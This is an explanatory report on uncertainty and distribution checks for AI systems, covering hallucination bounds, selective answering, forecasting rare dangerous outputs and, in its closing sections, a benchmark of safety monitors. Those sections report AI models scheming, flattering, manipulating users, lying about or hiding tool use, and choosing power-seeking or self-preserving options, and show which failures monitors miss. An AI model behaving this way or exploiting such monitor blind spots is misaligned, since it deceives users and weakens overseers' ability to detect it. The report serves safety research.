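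This agrees with the results for images, where top probability usually ranked errors better than scores designed to detect novelty. A novelty check is still useful, because a classifier can give a confident answer for a molecule that contains a chemical group absent from its training data, and a chemist reviewing the prediction would want to know that. But the fact that a substance lies within the applicability domain is weak evidence that the prediction is right, unless the domain takes the model's confidence into account.

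### People who see that an output has passed

People may check an answer less carefully once they know that it has passed a filter. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a doctor catches half of its errors, so 2.5 per cent of the final answers are wrong. A filter then lowers the error rate among accepted answers to 4 per cent, but the doctor trusts these answers more and catches only 30 per cent of the errors, so 2.8 per cent of the accepted answers are still wrong after the doctor's review. The Danish screening study contains a real case of misplaced trust.

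Krogh and colleagues told staff that the software would detect poor photographs, and also trained them to judge quality themselves. A few staff relied on the software and skipped their own check. The software flagged no photographs, not even the 62 that the experts later judged ungradable. The camera also made checking awkward, because it showed each photograph for only two seconds and staff had to reopen it to look more closely. In this case, a filter that never rejected anything may have been worse than no filter, since some staff would otherwise have checked the photographs themselves.

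The most direct experiment concerns refused inputs. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), people judged wildlife conservation data after a model had deferred to them. The experiment varied whether people were told that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. They were significantly more accurate when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction, probably because knowing about a deferral makes people more careful, while a doubtful prediction can mislead them.

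The fallback's error rate, F, therefore depends on what the system shows the people involved, so an engineer who measures it while they work alone may get the wrong value for the finished product. The same caution applies to the Mexican study, in which Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues calculated that counting a patient as a glaucoma suspect whenever either the tool or the resident did so would raise sensitivity from 63.0 per cent for the tool alone to 80.4 per cent. They combined the two sets of judgements afterwards. Residents who could see the tool's answer might have judged differently, making the gain larger or smaller.

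Bondi and colleagues' experiment does not show how people treat answers that the filter accepts. To find out, a team could show two groups of users the same accepted answers, including the wrong ones, and tell only one group that the answers had passed a check. The difference in how many errors each group catches would be the effect of telling users about the check. The team could include this effect when evaluating the filter, and might decide to run the filter without telling users that an answer has passed.

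## Distribution checks for language models

The checks in eye clinics, cars and chemistry compare an input with a narrow training set. A large language model learns from text that covers most of the public web, so almost any question resembles something in it. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, give two reasons why that text is a poor reference for a check. Developers usually don't publish it, and the model may do badly on some of it, so even a close match wouldn't show that the model can handle the question.

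Engineers therefore choose a narrower reference, such as the topics that a product is meant to cover, the examples used in fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), or the prompts on which the developers tested the model. A request for a poem resembles text in the model's original training data but falls outside the topics of a bank's mortgage assistant, so whether it counts as out-of-distribution depends on the reference.

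A classifier picks from a short list of labels, while a language model writes text that can be right in one sentence and false in the next. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, or unsupported statement. An intrinsic hallucination lacks support in the documents supplied with the question, and an extrinsic one lacks support in what the model should have learned in training. A true statement can be an intrinsic hallucination if the supplied documents don't support it, so an evaluator has to choose a definition before counting errors.

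### What each check refuses

| Check | What it compares | What it tends to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | The prompt with the product's stated scope | Requests about other subjects |
| Embedding distance | A list of numbers summarising the text with those for reference texts | Text on a different subject or in a different style |
| Perplexity | Each word or word fragment with a model's prediction of it | Text that the model finds hard to predict |
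| Activation distance | Numbers inside a network with those for reference conversations | Conversations that the network represents unusually |

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes how to build a filter for off-topic prompts. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, serves as the product's operational design domain, and the filter treats a user prompt as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set there. To train the filter, a language model writes many pairs of system and user prompts, some on-topic and some not. The filter returns the probability that a prompt is off-topic, and the developer chooses the level at which the product refuses the prompt or passes it to a person.

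Perplexity measures how predictable a text is. For a text of T tokens (words or word fragments) y₁ to y_T, written in response to x:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A fluent false answer can have low perplexity, because a wrong detail, such as a date, may be as predictable as the right one.

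None of these checks verifies that an answer is true. The mortgage assistant's topic filter would refuse the poem but accept a question about the fee for repaying a loan early, and the model might then invent a fee.

### False answers to ordinary questions

Language models can hallucinate often even on questions within a product's own subject. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) cites a finding that commercial tools that retrieve legal sources still hallucinate on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Some of those answers cite a real authority that doesn't support the claim.

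In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The question is ordinary, but birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model work out the next one.

Their theory sets a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays, of which five concern Albert Einstein, three concern Marie Curie, and one each concerns two obscure people. Then 20 per cent of the statements are about somebody who appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains,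 the more one-off items a sample contains, the more unseen items are likely to follow. Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but the same method works for millions. The model has no information about a new person's birthday, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

If sr is the share of training examples whose question appears just once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99 per cent probability:

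error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to its high-probability answers and how often those answers occur. With sr at 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the lower bound is about 18 per cent minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, which makes the bound uninformative.

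The theorem assumes that every training example is true and that questions in use come from the same distribution as training questions. A perfect distribution check would therefore accept every question and remove none of these errors. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift separately, among several other causes. Another is a model poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly.

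*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, though a further assumption avoids the problem. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The bound permits a hallucination rate below the share of once-seen facts here because miscalibration also rose.

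The floor applies only to a base model, one trained only to predict text. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. Later training could move a language model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent, which is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 0.1.

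### An early test on summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested how far the unfamiliarity of an input predicts a bad answer. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it other publishers' news, forum posts and chat dialogues. The model failed plainly on some CNN articles, for which its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

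Their distance score averages the network's internal vectors for a text, measures that average's Mahalanobis distance to the reference data, and subtracts its distance to general web text. On the summaries, it separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, because the model assigned lower perplexity to its summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles than to its summaries of the BBC ones.

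Human raters then judged 100 summaries from each of four collections. The next table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score and the raters order every pair of summaries the same way, and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the summary from the reference data | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, combined by adding percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

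The distance score was almost unrelated to quality on BBC articles. It beat perplexity on the mixture, probably because it distinguished between collections and the model did worse on some than on others. Perplexity had the opposite weakness, and its τ fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Combining the two helped on the mixture but made no real difference on BBC articles.

Distance scores did less well on translation. On mixed data, the better distance score had a τ of 0.195 with an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.286 for perplexity. Combining the two again did best, at 0.361. Adding a distance score to perplexity therefore helped when the inputs were varied, much as adding a novelty score to MSP helped on images.

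### Distance scores on newer models

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores in 12 settings, pairing four tasks with three chat models. The Mahalanobis distance and the relative version that Ren and colleagues used were both among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12. This is probably because a false answer comes from the same model as a true one and needn't look unusual inside the network.

No score was reliable in every setting. When one model had to answer from supplied documents, answer length was the best signal of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.75. The hallucination rate was 27 per cent among the shortest fifth of answers and 85 per cent among the longest fifth. The three models are small and much less capable than current ones, so the exact ranking of scores may not apply to newer models.

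Vazhentsev and colleagues had found the same weakness on two somewhat newer models. On most tasks, refusing answers based on the whole text's distance did about as well as refusing at random. They improved the score by measuring each token's distance at every layer and fitting the reference only to tokens from answers known to be good. A regression model then combined these distances with the probability of the whole answer.

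They measure a score by the share of the gap between random and ideal refusal that it closes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their combined score closed 35 per cent of the gap, and the answer's probability alone closed 28 per cent. When they trained the combined score on other collections instead, it closed only 12 per cent. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same change reduced the share less, from 82 to 68 per cent, which was still well above the 41 per cent for probability alone. When the reference set consists of good answers, the distance from it becomes closer to a correctness score, which can itself be less reliable on data unlike its training data.

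### Checking the evidence for an answer

Another approach is to check whether the answer is supported, however familiar the question looks. In SIEVES, Rodriguez and Rohrbach do this for questions about images. The answering model can zoom in, and it returns its answer and reasoning along with the parts of the image it examined. A second, smaller model scores whether the answer is right, whether those parts of the image are the right ones to examine, and whether their contents support the answer. A weighted sum of the three scores determines whether the system answers.

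Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the scoring model on one small open model's answers about natural photographs and financial documents. They then tested it, without adapting it, on five other collections and on two much stronger models, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro. The table shows the share of questions the system could answer within a given error rate when Gemini-3-Pro supplied the answers. It compares the system with a scorer of the same size that had the same evidence but had learned only to predict whether answers were right.

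| Questions | Accuracy with no refusals | Permitted error rate | Coverage, simpler scorer | Coverage, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in photographs (V* Bench) | 94.3% | 5% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| Very high-resolution images (HR-Bench-8k) | 90.1% | 1% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Diagrams, tables and aerial images (MME-RealWorld-Lite) | 63.2% | 5% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Questions written to be hard for models (AdVQA) | 81.4% | 10% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
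| Photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz) | 43.6% | 20% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

The first row is the easiest case, because the model was already right 94.3 per cent of the time. The last row is the most discouraging. The model there was right on 43.6 per cent of questions, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 54.5 per cent of them at a 20 per cent error rate, but with SIEVES it answered 8.1 per cent.

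These coverages also depend on finding the right threshold for each collection. In a separate test with o3, Rodriguez and Rohrbach set the threshold on held-out questions of the kind used in training and used it for all five collections. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a refusal earned 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions and the simpler scorer 6.6. Based on the published accuracies, answering every question would have averaged about 7.5, which is worse than SIEVES but better than the simpler scorer. On the high-resolution images, however, SIEVES earned 18 points, while answering every question would have earned about 46, because the threshold made SIEVES refuse too many questions.

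### Failures too rare for the tests to show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, sees no dangerous answers, and installs a check that accepts only prompts like those in the test. If one such prompt in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, the test had a 99 per cent chance of finding none. A product that accepts 10 million prompts a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean test of 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent.

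In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to forecast such failures from small tests. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The team estimated that chance, p, for every test prompt. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest p.

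Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they find that it often follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

They fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line. In the invented example below, the first two rows are test results and the last two are forecasts.

| Riskiest prompt in | Chance of a dangerous answer each time |
|---|---|
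| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The chances in the first two rows are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the next two chances are 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸.

Small risks also add up across many prompts, even if no single prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

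Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases involving requests for dangerous information. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. It also forecast fairly accurately how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions.

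A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far more informative than a count of zero failures. The experiments covered increases in the number of prompts of at most about a thousandfold, and real products handle far more. They also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Users who change their requests in response to the model would break that assumption, and the team did not test this case.

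### Adding distribution checks to a safety classifier

Developers often run a safety classifier alongside a language model to flag conversations in which the model behaves badly. The classifier may miss kinds of bad behaviour absent from its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distribution checks can catch the behaviour that classifiers miss. Its benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

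Existing classifiers have already learned from so many examples that it is hard to find a failure they haven't met. The team therefore trained its own, on about 85,000 conversations from which it had excluded seven kinds of failure, and then tested it on those seven. It added two distribution checks. One used perplexity, measured by a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other used the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations from those for safe conversations. The system flagged a conversation when this sum was above a threshold:

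combined score = classifier score + λ · distribution score

The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, on familiar conversations. They set the threshold so that the system flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for a classifier with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both distribution checks |
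|---|---|---|
| Compliance with prompts designed to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tools that failed or didn't exist | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |
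| Average including familiar unsafe conversations | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The checks improved detection of four kinds of failure, but the other three still went almost entirely undetected. On average across the seven kinds, the combined system still missed 61 per cent of failures. The published average detection rate in the last row is higher because it also counts familiar unsafe conversations, of which each system caught about 91 per cent. If 100 in a million conversations contained failures, split equally among the seven kinds, the classifier alone would miss about 69 and the combined system about 61. Each system would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

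Feng and colleagues identified causes for some of the misses. When a model lies about a tool, only a few words of a long conversation are unusual, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them. The activation distance helped least where the classifier represented new failures and familiar conversations similarly. Image networks whose training did not require them to separate cats from dogs had the same problem.

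Enlarging the classifier improved recall more than adding the checks in one model family but not in another, so it was not clearly a better use of resources. In the Qwen2.5 family, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with one about 20 times larger raised average recall on the seven kinds of failure from 21.5 to 28.5 per cent, while adding both checks to the small classifier raised it to 29.9 per cent. In the Gemma 2 family, adding the checks to the smallest classifier raised recall from 21.4 to 27.4 per cent, while the largest classifier reached 32.9 per cent without them.

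The 1 per cent false alarm rate holds only for familiar conversations. To test harmless but unusual ones, the team translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With the perplexity check it flagged 10.9 per cent, and with both checks 97.8 per cent. If 5 per cent of a product's harmless conversations were in a language missing from the reference data, the full system would flag nearly 6 per cent of all harmless conversations instead of 1 per cent.

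In this case, adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false-alarm rate of the classifier with the activation distance from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, while its average recall, counting familiar unsafe conversations, stayed at 44.8 per cent. But someone must first notice each harmless kind of novelty and confirm that it is harmless. Perplexity alone may suit a product with varied users better, since it provided 4.9 of the 7.9 points gained on the seven kinds of failure, with far fewer false alarms.

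Feng and colleagues also trained the classifier on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. Average recall, calculated from their published figures, was about 52 per cent, higher than with the distribution checks, but recall on insecure code was still only 1.9 per cent. Some of the gain came from kinds of failure that resemble each other, such as the two that involve tools. A developer can only train on failures that somebody has already found.
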